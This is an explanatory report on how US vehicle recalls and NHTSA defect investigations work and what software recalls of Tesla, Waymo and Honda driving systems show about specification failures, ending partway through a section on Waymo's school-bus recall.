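# What automotive software recalls reveal about specification failures in autonomous systems

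## How vehicle recalls and defect investigations work

In the United States, a vehicle recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, and it obliges the manufacturer to fix the defect for free. The manufacturer files the declaration with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety, in a public document called a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. Despite its name, a recall doesn't always require owners to return their vehicles or stop driving them, because manufacturers can fix some defects with a wireless software update.

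The defect rules that courts and regulators worked out for wheels, carburetors and steering arms now also cover software that steers and brakes, including the software in driverless taxis. These rules have produced a dated public record of autonomous vehicles doing the wrong thing on real streets, written largely by the companies that built them. In some of these cases, the software worked as designed, but the designed behavior was wrong for the situation.

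### Who is supposed to be watching the road

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) publishes a scale that engineers use to classify driving automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of its crash-reporting order, takes its legal definitions from that scale.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with either steering or speed, but not both at once | Stay fully and continuously engaged in driving |
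| 2 | Controls steering and speed together, in some circumstances | Stay fully and continuously engaged in driving |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in some circumstances | Be ready to take over whenever the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving and monitors the surroundings, in limited conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the software is an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task within set conditions. A Level 2 system that steers a car along a highway for an hour is still driver assistance, because its design relies on a person to notice whatever the system misses.

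What counts as a failure depends on how driving is divided between the human and the software. If a Level 2 car does not react to a stopped truck, the driver is supposed to see the truck and brake. A Level 4 car has no driver to rely on, so the software has to handle the truck itself. It also has to detect when the car is outside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. Level 3 falls between the two. The driver may stop watching the road, so the system has to detect when it needs the driver to take over.

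### What the law counts as a defect

The governing statute, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, defines a defect almost circularly, to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". Courts worked out what counts as a defect in the 1970s, mostly in cases against General Motors. In Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, NHTSA (2016) collected those rulings and applied them to automated vehicles. The bulletin does not have the force of law, but the statute and rulings behind it do bind manufacturers.

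Whether a manufacturer owes a recall depends on two questions. One is whether a defect exists, and the evidence for that is usually past failures. In the 1975 wheels case, the court held that a vehicle is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, where "significant" means little more than "not trivial". The performance record can be enough to establish a defect, even if nobody has found a broken part or explained the engineering. NHTSA's position is that a defect also exists where engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, even if the software has never failed in use. A company that discovers a dangerous behaviour in simulation could therefore owe a recall before the first crash.

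The other question is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. Ordinarily, this requires that a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths be likely. The threshold is much lower for severe hazards. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could start engine fires, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries too many. A defect that causes loss of vehicle control can count as safety-related regardless of how many injuries are expected.

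These rules cover software because NHTSA treats it as motor vehicle equipment. That includes code, data and updates released after the sale. If software introduces an unreasonable risk into braking, steering or acceleration, the manufacturer must treat that as a defect and issue a recall, even if the software has no safety purpose. Failing to supply an update can also be a defect if it leaves a safety risk.

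The bulletin also complicates the division of labour in the table above. The wheels ruling covered failures that result from reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners, and the court noted that the Act protects lackadaisical owners as well as careful ones. NHTSA applies the same reasoning to inattentive drivers. For example, a semi-autonomous system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets the driver give up control but does not adequately allow for a distracted driver who must suddenly take it back. So a manufacturer cannot rule out a defect just by pointing to a manual that tells the driver to watch the road.

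None of this requires NHTSA to have written a technical standard first, which matters a great deal for driverless cars because existing federal standards mostly concern hardware. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal that would drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keep the same stopping distances. NHTSA considers whether the software brakes at the right moment to be a separate question, which the brake standard does not address. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill pending in Congress at midyear, would direct the agency to write safety rules specific to automated vehicles. Without such rules, the agency handles bad driving decisions mainly as possible defects.

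The legal term "defect" covers both a cracked wheel and a badly chosen software priority, so a recall alone does not show which kind of problem a vehicle had.

### From a complaint to a recall query

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation learns of possible defects from owner complaints, formal petitions, manufacturers' reports of deaths and injuries, crash reports and media stories. It then follows a fairly regular process, and the prefix of each case number shows the type of case: DP for a defect petition, PE for a preliminary evaluation, EA for an engineering analysis and RQ for a recall query. The next two digits give the year.

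Anyone can file a petition with NHTSA, which must then grant or deny it. The petition does not require the manufacturer to do anything. NHTSA does not have to open an investigation when it receives a complaint, but a few complaints can be enough to prompt one. Its investigation records for November 2026 include a preliminary evaluation of a child car seat based on five reports of chest clips breaking into pieces.

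In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA takes its first real look at how many products a suspected defect affects, what might be causing it, and how dangerous it is. For automated vehicles, video can help prompt one. According to Covington, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, a company running automated cars in Texas, in May 2026 after reviewing footage of several incidents and the company's own crash reports. The agency said it was concerned about the driving system's "competence" in changing lanes and in responding to other vehicles and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. The agency was investigating how well the system drives, and its description did not mention any component.

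If the concern remains, NHTSA can move to an engineering analysis, which examines scope and severity in more depth. In November 2026, after 701 complaints, NHTSA opened one into Honda and Acura engines that allegedly fail to restart after shutting off at a stop. NHTSA can close a case at either stage without a recall. A manufacturer can also file a recall at any point, even without an investigation.

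NHTSA has the same power to demand information in a preliminary evaluation as in an engineering analysis. At either stage, the Safety Act lets the agency require any person to file reports or answer specific questions. Anyone who refuses faces civil penalties. NHTSA's 2025 order, which rests on the same power, lists these as up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

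An open investigation cannot by itself force a repair. Before NHTSA can order a recall, it must give the manufacturer a chance to argue against the finding, then determine that a defect exists and poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA seldom issues such an order, since manufacturers usually file a recall on their own first.

A manufacturer must file a Part 573 report within five working days of determining that its product contains a safety defect. This deadline sets no fixed limit on how long the company can take to decide whether a problem is a safety defect, which may be weeks or months.

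After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the recall covered the right vehicles and whether its remedy worked. The agency has the same power to demand answers as in the earlier stages, and a query can lead to a wider recall or a second one. The trigger can again be small. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query into rear-view cameras that still froze after the recall repair, based on five owner complaints and failures that Ford had reported.

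### The crash-reporting order

Ordinary reporting rules work poorly for automated vehicles. Large manufacturers already send NHTSA "early warning" reports of deaths and injuries. But according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing that justifies the agency's crash-reporting order to the White House budget office, these reports arrive only once a quarter and cover only incidents in which someone has alleged a defect. They also do not identify which vehicles had automation, and a company that only operates driverless cars may not have to file them.

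NHTSA responded with Standing General Order 2021-01. It served the order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and has amended it three times since. There was talk of repeal early in the second Trump administration, but NHTSA instead issued an amendment in April 2025 that took effect that June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the amendment kept the order's structure and significantly eased some of its obligations.

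Under the amended order, a company must report a crash if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash, and if the outcome meets certain criteria. The company must report crashes in the serious tier within five calendar days of receiving notice. This tier covers any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A tow-away also counts for automated driving systems, but no longer for Level 2 systems.

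A second tier applies only to automated driving systems. Companies with these systems must report less serious crashes by the fifteenth of the following month if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck something.

The definition of "notice" is deliberately broad. A lawsuit, a customer's email or a news story starts the reporting period, whether or not the company has verified it. Even so, a manufacturer may learn of a crash involving driver assistance late or never. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* points out that most Level 2 cars are privately owned and many transmit little data, so the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

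Before 2025, companies had to report the worst crashes within one day and submit an updated report within ten days. NHTSA's case for relaxing this is fairly persuasive, because its own follow-up often did not begin for several days and companies tended to call the agency directly about notable crashes anyway. The change in which crashes must be reported may matter more. Earlier versions of the requirement covered every crash of an automated driving system. Now companies don't have to report a minor collision if another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage was small. NHTSA designed this exemption to remove cases in which the automated car was simply standing still. It acknowledges that a stationary car can contribute to a crash, but relies on the more severe cases still being reportable.

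The order remains in force. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, reports that the agency considered fourteen public comments, most of them supportive, and decided to keep the order in its current form. At that point the order named 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 9,600 reports and updates a year. The three-year reporting obligation runs to April 2028, and the agency plans a rulemaking that would make the order a permanent regulation.

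NHTSA also declined to require reports of near-misses, saying this would add to companies' burden. A crash is reportable under the order only if there is physical impact, so a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything generates no report, however dangerous the manoeuvre. NHTSA has to learn of such behaviour in other ways, such as through a complaint, a video or the company's own monitoring.

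### Reading a Part 573 report

The reports follow a standard form, and for software it helps to know what each field can bear.

Near the top of the recall report, the manufacturer enters the population, which is the number of products that may contain the defect, and an estimate of the percentage that actually do. For a software release, the population is every vehicle or driving system that ran the release, including those that never met the situation in which the software goes wrong, so it is not a count of failures. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging a recall by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, lists 3,791 driving systems as potentially affected. In the recall number, an E after the year marks a recall of equipment, here the driving system, and a V marks a recall of vehicles.

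The next part describes the defect and the safety risk it creates. In software cases, this is usually the most informative part and is worth reading slowly, because a single sentence may include the triggering condition, the type of road and the sequence of actions.

The cause of the defect has its own field. In a mechanical recall, it might describe a bolt that a supplier didn't tighten enough. In a software recall, it can be vague or empty, and a company can legally establish a defect without identifying its root cause. When the field is blank, readers have to infer the cause from the description, with some caution. The flooding letter, for example, has no line for the cause. In it, NHTSA says that on faster roads a car running this software might "slow and then drive" into a flooded stretch. The slowing suggests that the system had detected something ahead and that the problem was what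 it did next, but this inference rests on one verb, and a fuller technical account could overturn it.

The chronology is a dated account of how the manufacturer reached its determination: when the first reports came in, what the engineers tested, when the company met NHTSA, and when it decided. It is the best public source for how long a failure went unrecognised, although the company is describing its own conduct.

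The last item in the report is the remedy, with a schedule for carrying it out. A company may file before it has a permanent remedy. It then describes any interim remedy it has put in place, and NHTSA requires an amended report once the permanent one exists. In the flooding case, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on the software. After a recall begins, the manufacturer must file eight consecutive quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, so reporting lasts about five years.

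NHTSA's acknowledgement letters, like the one on flooding, condense a filing to a page or two. They describe the affected vehicles, the problem, its consequence and the remedy, but leave out the chronology, so anyone interested in how long the problem took to find needs the Part 573 report itself.

### Over-the-air updates and recalls filed after the fix

An over-the-air update is software that a vehicle downloads wirelessly, without visiting a workshop. A company that runs its own fleet of driverless taxis can make repairs very quickly this way because it has no private owners to persuade. In an ordinary recall, the company announces the defect and then repairs the cars over the following months or years, but with driverless fleets the repair sometimes comes first. Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars might pass stopped school buses, and NHTSA's records show that it had finished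 updating every affected vehicle 23 days earlier.

The law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA if a defect in its cars posed an unreasonable risk on public roads, even if a later download fixes it. NHTSA tracks over-the-air fixes under the same recall framework as repairs at a service centre.

A recall can also come before the repair, which is the more familiar order. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges a recall that Waymo filed while the software correction was still in development, with restrictions on freeway driving in the meantime. The recall date therefore doesn't reliably indicate the repair date, which may fall weeks before or months after it.

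The late filing is also useful because it puts a description of the fault and a claimed completion date on the public record, where others can check them against the cars' later behaviour. A completion date shows that the new software reached the vehicles, not that the behaviour stopped. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into the school-bus remedy because most of the incidents it had identified came after the date Waymo reported the fix complete.

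## What counts as a specification failure, and what does not

A specification is whatever a system's designers want it to do. They may write it down as requirements, code it as priorities, or leave it implicit in the targets they train and test against. A specification failure is an unwanted action that a system takes even though it follows its specification, or because the specification does not cover the situation.

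To a bystander, a specification failure can look the same as a fault, a performance limit or a driver error. In a fault, a component doesn't meet its specification, as when a wire breaks or a program freezes. A performance limit is a shortfall in sensing, prediction or control that remains when nothing has broken, such as a camera's inability to pick out a pedestrian in heavy rain. In a driver error, the car responds correctly to the controls, but the driver has used them wrongly, for example by pressing the wrong pedal.

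The distinction matters mainly because each kind of failure needs a different repair. Engineers correct a fault by bringing the component back to its specification. They can address a performance limit with better sensors, more training or tighter operating limits. Neither approach helps much when the specification itself is wrong, and a company that tests its cars only against that specification won't detect the error, because the cars will pass.

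### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

The division between two international standards for car engineers largely separates specification failures from other failures. One of them, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, give a flipped bit in a memory cell and a software deadlock as typical examples. They consider such faults well understood because the industry has effective defences, including error-correcting codes, watchdog monitors and redundant hardware.

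ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has malfunctioned. It traces them to two kinds of functional insufficiency. Insufficient performance means the system can't do what its designers specified. Insufficient specification means the designers specified the wrong behavior or left out something the system needed to do. Something outside the car, such as glare, bad weather or an unusual road user, can expose either kind, and the standard calls this a triggering condition.

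Fu and colleagues describe a test car turning right at a T-junction while a pedestrian walks toward the road. The car's cameras detect and correctly track the pedestrian, but the software doesn't predict that the pedestrian will cross. The car doesn't slow down, and the human driver takes over. No part of the car has a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term.

It's harder to decide which half of ISO 21448 the incident belongs to. The software's performance was insufficient if the designers required it to predict this kind of crossing and it couldn't, but the specification was insufficient if nobody had listed a pedestrian stepping out at that point as something to predict. A video would look the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying visible errors, such as a missed object or a wrongly predicted path, because tracing the root cause requires detailed information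 about the car's internal components. Outsiders rarely have that information, so a recall filing that describes the design can be more useful than hours of footage.

### A test to apply

A reader of a recall filing can ask whether the action would still have occurred if every component had done what its designers intended. If so, the reader can then ask which instruction, priority or omission produced it.

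| Type of failure | Would the action still have occurred? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Specification failure | Yes | The instruction, priority or omission behind it |
| Fault | No | The component that departed from its specification |
| Performance limit | No, although nothing had broken | The sensing, prediction or control task that was too hard |
| Human error | The machine carried out a person's mistaken command | The command, and whether the controls invited it |

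The fault in a specification can be an instruction that tells the car to do the unwanted thing, a priority that ranks one goal above another when they conflict (as may have happened in Waymo's school-bus recall), or an omission that leaves the car without a rule for the situation. Naming the fault also checks the first answer, because someone who answers "yes" but can't point to one of these three is only guessing.

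The phrase "what its designers meant" has to refer to what they wanted each component to do, such as report objects within a certain range, predict paths, or brake above a certain level of risk. If it referred to their overall hopes, nothing would count as a specification failure, since no designer wants a car to hit anyone. A specification failure occurs when every component works as intended and the result is still wrong.

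Whether something is "unwanted" also depends on who is judging it. A feature can please its designers and the car's owner but still break the law or be unwanted by other road users. So a specification failure always involves a standard outside the specification. On public roads, that standard is usually traffic law and the safety of other people.

### A car designed to roll through stop signs

Tesla's rolling-stop recall is the easiest case to classify, because Tesla put the answer in its filing. In October 2020 the company sent an update to a limited group of drivers who had early access to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system. The update allowed a car to pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without coming to a complete stop. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), this happened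 only when seven conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

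If any condition failed, the car was supposed to stop completely.

The car would have rolled through the stop sign even if every component had worked perfectly, because it was designed to. The second question is just as easy to answer, since the instruction and its conditions are in the filing. Tesla described the design in the field for the cause of the defect, and estimated that 100% of the 53,822 affected vehicles had the defect.

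The conditions show that someone at Tesla had thought about the danger. They also show how a specification failure can make a performance limit more dangerous. If detection were perfect, the car would have rolled through only when no relevant road user was nearby. But detection isn't perfect, and a full stop gives the car and everyone else a little more time to notice a mistake. Tesla's design removed that extra time whenever the software determined that the conditions were met, including when it was wrong.

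Tesla's rolling-stop recall can fairly be described as a disagreement over driving policy, but it still counts as a specification failure. The function let cars enter intersections without stopping where a sign required a stop, and Tesla accepted in its filing that this may increase the risk of a collision. Owners had to switch the function on, but their consent doesn't bind other road users, such as cyclists. Plenty of human drivers roll through empty intersections, and Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports connected with the function. These points don't rule out a specification failure, but they do show that one needn't involve carelessness. Tesla decided on the recall on January 20, 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA that month, and the remedy was to disable the function.

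### False braking from a communication fault

A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled cars that braked for no good reason. The cause was a fault, though to a driver it might have seemed like a bad braking rule. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains in unusual detail how the fault led to the braking.

On October 23, 2021, Tesla released new software to its early-access drivers. The software could break communication between the car's two onboard chips when the car woke from one of two standby modes in which one chip sleeps to save power. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should have. This could produce negative velocity readings for nearby vehicles, which could set off false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

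In this case, the answer to the first question is no. The designers meant the chips to communicate, and the false readings would not have appeared if the chips had done so. The case also shows why the question has to cover every component. The emergency braking may have responded correctly to the data it received, since a car should brake if the vehicle ahead really is moving backwards. Someone who examined only the braking software could find nothing wrong with it and mistakenly blame the braking rule.

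The repair was correspondingly simple, because the engineers knew what state they had to restore and didn't have to debate how cautiously the car should brake. Customers began reporting false braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On the affected cars, it disabled the warnings and emergency braking, reverted to an earlier version, or both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the problem at will and had found the cause. They tested a fix overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

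For a fault like this one, the relevant specification is the one for the car's behaviour, not the test plan. Tesla's test plan evidently didn't catch the problem with waking from standby, but almost any fault that reaches customers got past some test. If gaps in testing counted as specification failures, almost every fault would be one and the term would stop being useful. What the company should have tested is a legitimate but separate question.

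### Braking at harmless objects

Emergency braking can also go wrong with no fault anywhere, because the system has to detect hazards from imperfect evidence. Lowering the amount of evidence required to brake makes the car brake more often for shadows or cars in the next lane, while raising it makes the car miss more real hazards.

Let p be the probability that the object is a real hazard, M the harm of failing to brake for a real hazard, and F the harm of braking when there is none. Braking is the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). Suppose the designers consider a missed hazard 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 braking events would be false alarms, and the system would be working as designed. These numbers are illustrative, and a real system may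 not calculate the threshold explicitly, but any system that must either brake or not brake has some such threshold.

The largest Honda investigation shows how hard it is to tell from outside where a company drew the line. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in 2022 after 278 complaints that the Collision Mitigation Braking System in CR-V and Accord cars had activated inadvertently, sometimes with large changes in speed. In April 2024, NHTSA (2024) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and extended it to 2020–2022 models. By then the agency had 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related, and it attached a list of 1,294 report numbers. In a separate analysis of the Honda Insight and Passport that followed in 2025, NHTSA counted 475 reports, after removing duplicates, among an estimated 295,125 vehicles.

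Honda said some customers may not have understood what the emergency braking system can and can't do, according to Quartz's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. Owners told NHTSA that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem and had described such stops as normal.

A perfect detector would eliminate the false braking, which suggests a performance limit. Part of the behaviour may also have been a choice, because Honda's engineers presumably knew their detector was imperfect and had to accept some rate of false alarms. The most workable approach is to compare the actual rate of false braking with the rate the designers accepted. If the actual rate is much higher, the system isn't performing as its designers wanted. If the rates match and are still too high, the designers set the threshold wrongly, which is a specification failure because it reflects a bad priority.

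The complaints don't include the target rate, so we can't tell from them which of these applies to the Hondas. If the dealers were right that the stops were normal, that would point toward the threshold. But a dealer's remark to a customer is weak evidence about engineering, and a dealer who can't reproduce a fault may call the car normal for lack of another explanation.

NHTSA doesn't need to resolve this, since it can find a defect from the performance record alone. It can also close a case without deciding why the cars braked. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency ended a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected deceleration in Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The agency was judging risk, and a car can have a badly chosen threshold without posing enough danger to justify a recall.

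### When the machine may not have acted at all

For some complaints, the first question is whether the car did anything its driver hadn't commanded. Sudden unintended acceleration is the classic example. A driver reports that the car surged forward while their foot was on the brake or off both pedals, and often nobody else saw the pedals.

During the Toyota inquiries, public suspicion centred on the electronic throttle, which replaces the mechanical link between pedal and engine with sensors, wires and a computer. NHTSA couldn't answer the concerns convincingly, so it brought in NASA to examine the system. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, then reviewed the episode. Its report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, found that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation of the throttle electronics. It cited the agency's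 original investigations, its analysis of thousands of complaints, the data recorders from suspect crashes and NASA's examination.

NHTSA has most often attributed such cases to drivers pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, floor mats trapping the accelerator, or pedals sticking. Physical evidence can help distinguish these causes. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake isn't wearing out the brakes, so the committee considered that error improbable if the brakes were badly damaged or had faded gradually while the driver fought to control the speed.

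The floor mat cases are hard to classify. The mat held the accelerator pedal down when no one was pressing it, and the throttle responded to the pedal's position. If Toyota's specification had no rule for a driver who brakes while the accelerator is stuck, one could call that an omission, and the specification may then have contributed even though a mat trapped the pedal. The committee accepted NHTSA's reasons for blaming drivers' pedal mistakes in certain other cases, but said this should not stop the agency from considering whether something about the vehicle had contributed to the mistake.

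In December 2019 the investor Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall Tesla vehicles over unintended acceleration. Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* reports that Sparks held a short position in Tesla stock at the time, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make his claim false. The petition cited 232 complaints, 203 of which involved crashes. NHTSA added 14 more and denied the petition in January 2021. It attributed the incidents to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that the agency found no evidence that a fault in the accelerator pedals, motor control or brakes had contributed.

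Two petitions in 2023 challenged that conclusion on different grounds. One, from Costas Lakafossis, accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but blamed the design of the controls. He argued that Tesla's controls differ from those of petrol cars in ways that encourage pedal errors, such as one-pedal driving, in which easing off the accelerator also slows the car. If the evidence had supported this, it would have been a strong candidate for a specification failure, because the design would have produced the mistake even though every part of the car worked. NHTSA denied the petition in March 2026. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026), the agency found very few relevant incidents, and data showed that the vehicles had responded as intended.

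The other petition alleged an electronic fault in which an electrical problem could raise the car's recorded pedal position with no foot on the pedal. This claim is hard to examine because that record is the usual evidence against the driver. If the petitioner were right, the log would show the accelerator being pressed whether or not the driver had pressed it.

NHTSA opened a review of this petition in June 2023 and closed it on December 4, 2026, by which time it covered an estimated 2.2 million vehicles. The agency considered driver error the likely cause and found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis with reports of sudden unintended acceleration" (quoted in Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026), the review analysed 23 incidents, and in all of them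 a human was driving with neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving engaged.

On this evidence, the Tesla acceleration complaints should not be counted as specification failures, or as failures of driving automation at all. The best reason is that no one has demonstrated such a fault. In response to a later petition about Toyota, NHTSA said it knew of no theory of sudden acceleration from throttle electronics or software that anyone had reproduced in a vehicle under driving conditions. By contrast, Tesla's engineers reproduced the 2021 braking fault in less than a day. A fault that no one can reproduce may still be real, as the Honda owners whose dealers found nothing could rightly point out. But after repeated investigations, no one has demonstrated another cause, so "likely" driver error is a reasonable conclusion until someone does.

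### An open allegation about school zones

In the most recent dispute, the automated system was apparently driving, but nobody has yet established what it did. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones while the automated driving system is engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates the population at 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, one a complaint to the agency and three social media posts that the petitioner supplied as video links. There are no reported crashes.

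Even if the videos are genuine and show what the petitioner believes they show, they wouldn't identify the type of failure. The car might have failed to detect the sign or the flashing lights, which would be a performance limit. It might have had a broken clock or a corrupted map, which would be a fault. The designers might have omitted a rule for limits that apply only at certain hours, which would be a specification failure. They might also have programmed the car to keep up with surrounding traffic even when the traffic is speeding, which would be a specification failure caused by a bad priority. To choose among these four explanations, NHTSA would need to see what the car detected, what speed limit it registered and what its target speed was.

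### What bug counts miss

Joshua Garcia and colleagues took a more systematic approach in 2020, classifying 499 bugs in the code of Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Their scheme has 13 root causes, such as wrong numerical values, missing conditional checks and mismanaged memory, and 20 symptoms, such as faulty speed control or mishandled traffic lights.

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended that scheme to 1,331 bug fixes in the same two projects. They searched 15,099 merged pull requests (sets of changes the developers had accepted) for words like "fix", "bug" and "error", and kept only fixes that changed a single file. Two of the researchers, both contributors to the projects, labelled each fix independently and then settled their differences. The team catalogued 27 recurring repairs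 related to driving functions and 15 related to the form of the code. Common ones involve path planning, data flow and configuration.

This is useful for anyone who wants to repair code, and some of these bugs could put a car in danger. But the method counts fixes, so it misses any specification failure that developers haven't recognised as a mistake. Developers would probably have added Tesla's rolling stop to such a project as a new feature, and they might have recorded its removal as a changed setting, without using any of the search words.

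The single-file rule excludes more. Chen and colleagues sensibly chose it so that they could study one bug at a time, but a change in driving policy may touch planning, prediction and maps together. Retraining a neural network or forbidding the car to drive in heavy rain may not look like a code fix. The selection affects the counts even within the sample. The study found 993 fixes among Autoware's 5,391 merged pull requests, or 18%, and 338 among Apollo's 9,708, or about 3.5%. The two teams probably package and label their changes differently, since it's hard to believe that one project needed repair five times as often as the other.

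The categories also describe the error in the code, not the reason for it. An error labeled "missing conditional checks" may be a fault, where the programmer forgot a check that the requirements called for, or an omission from the specification, where nobody thought of the situation in which the car would need the check. The same few lines of code would repair either one. The word "crash" can also mislead a newcomer, since in this scheme it means that the program ended improperly.

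A study that starts with behaviour produces very different results. Fu and colleagues examined more than 2,500 disengagements from the reports companies filed with California for 2021. In a disengagement, either the test car's automation or its human driver ends automated driving. They found that functional insufficiencies caused disengagements five times as often as faults did. They also watched more than ten hours of road-test videos, comparing the street with the car's display of what it perceived, and sorted the errors into problems with the car's model of the world, its planned motion, its handling of traffic rules and its operating limits.

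The five-to-one ratio supports the claim that looking only for malfunctions would have missed the cause of most of these disengagements. It doesn't show that most failures lie in the specification, because it combines insufficient specification with insufficient performance. The missed pedestrians and bad predictions in the study's examples look mostly like performance problems. Fu and colleagues also warn that the company reports are often ambiguous and vary in detail. It remains unknown how many of the disengagements came from a specification that was wrong or didn't cover the situation.

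### Driving policies that nobody wrote down

The test assumes that designers intended a specific behavior. That's easy to accept for a function with seven coded conditions, but less obvious for a learned driving policy, in which a neural network trained on large amounts of driving turns camera images into steering and speed. Nobody writes a rule about stop signs for such a network. A critic could argue that it has no specification to violate, only a general wish that it drive well. On this view, every bad action would be a performance limit, and the remedy would always be more training.

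Tesla's recalls suggest how the evidence changes when no one can identify a separate function. In February 2023, a year after agreeing to disable rolling stops, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. According to Fortune (2023), the notice's examples of unsafe behaviour included going straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane and, once again, not coming to a complete stop. These examples describe only what the cars did, whereas in 2022 a reader could find the instruction that made them roll through stops.

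Even without a written rule, the designers' choices together define what counts as success, which is what a specification does. They chose the objective that training rewards, the driving examples the network learns from, the tests a new version must pass before release, and where and when the car may drive.

The test still works if the first question becomes whether a policy that did perfectly on its training objective, and passed every release test, would still have taken this action. If a network is trained only to imitate human drivers, many of whom roll through stop signs, a perfect imitator would roll through them too. More training of the same kind would bring the network closer to that behavior, so the failure lies in the choice of what to imitate. If the examples contained only full stops and the network still rolled through, the failure would be a performance limit, because the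 network would have learned badly from its examples.

Sometimes the objective doesn't favor one behavior over another. If the training examples and tests contain no flooded roads, a policy that stops at the water and a policy that drives in can score equally well. Chance details of training may determine which one the company gets. This fits the second part of the definition, which covers cases the specification doesn't address.

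Specification failures are harder to identify in a learned policy than in coded rules. An engineer can read a coded condition and see that the car obeyed it, but nobody can observe a version of a learned policy that has learned its objective perfectly. Engineers therefore have to argue about what the objective would have rewarded. For evidence, they can check the training examples or find out whether any release test would have rejected the behaviour. The strongest evidence they are likely to get is a test that the policy passed but should have failed. Even then, many cases will be mixed, with an objective that only weakly discouraged the action and a network that only partly learned to avoid it.

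## When one driving rule overrides another

Two sensible driving rules can produce a dangerous action when a car can't obey both and the software follows the wrong one. For example, drivers should keep out of the way of buses, and they should also stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. A car can nearly always do both, so software that ranks these rules in the wrong order may run for a long time before anyone notices the mistake.

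Waymo's school-bus recall is the best-documented case of this, because the company explained the conflict in its filing.

### Waiting for a school bus, and getting out of its way

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo driving systems. The cause field is blank, but the defect description gives the mechanism. Waymo had designed its software to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. This is reasonable in a city, where a car stopped in front of a departing bus should move.

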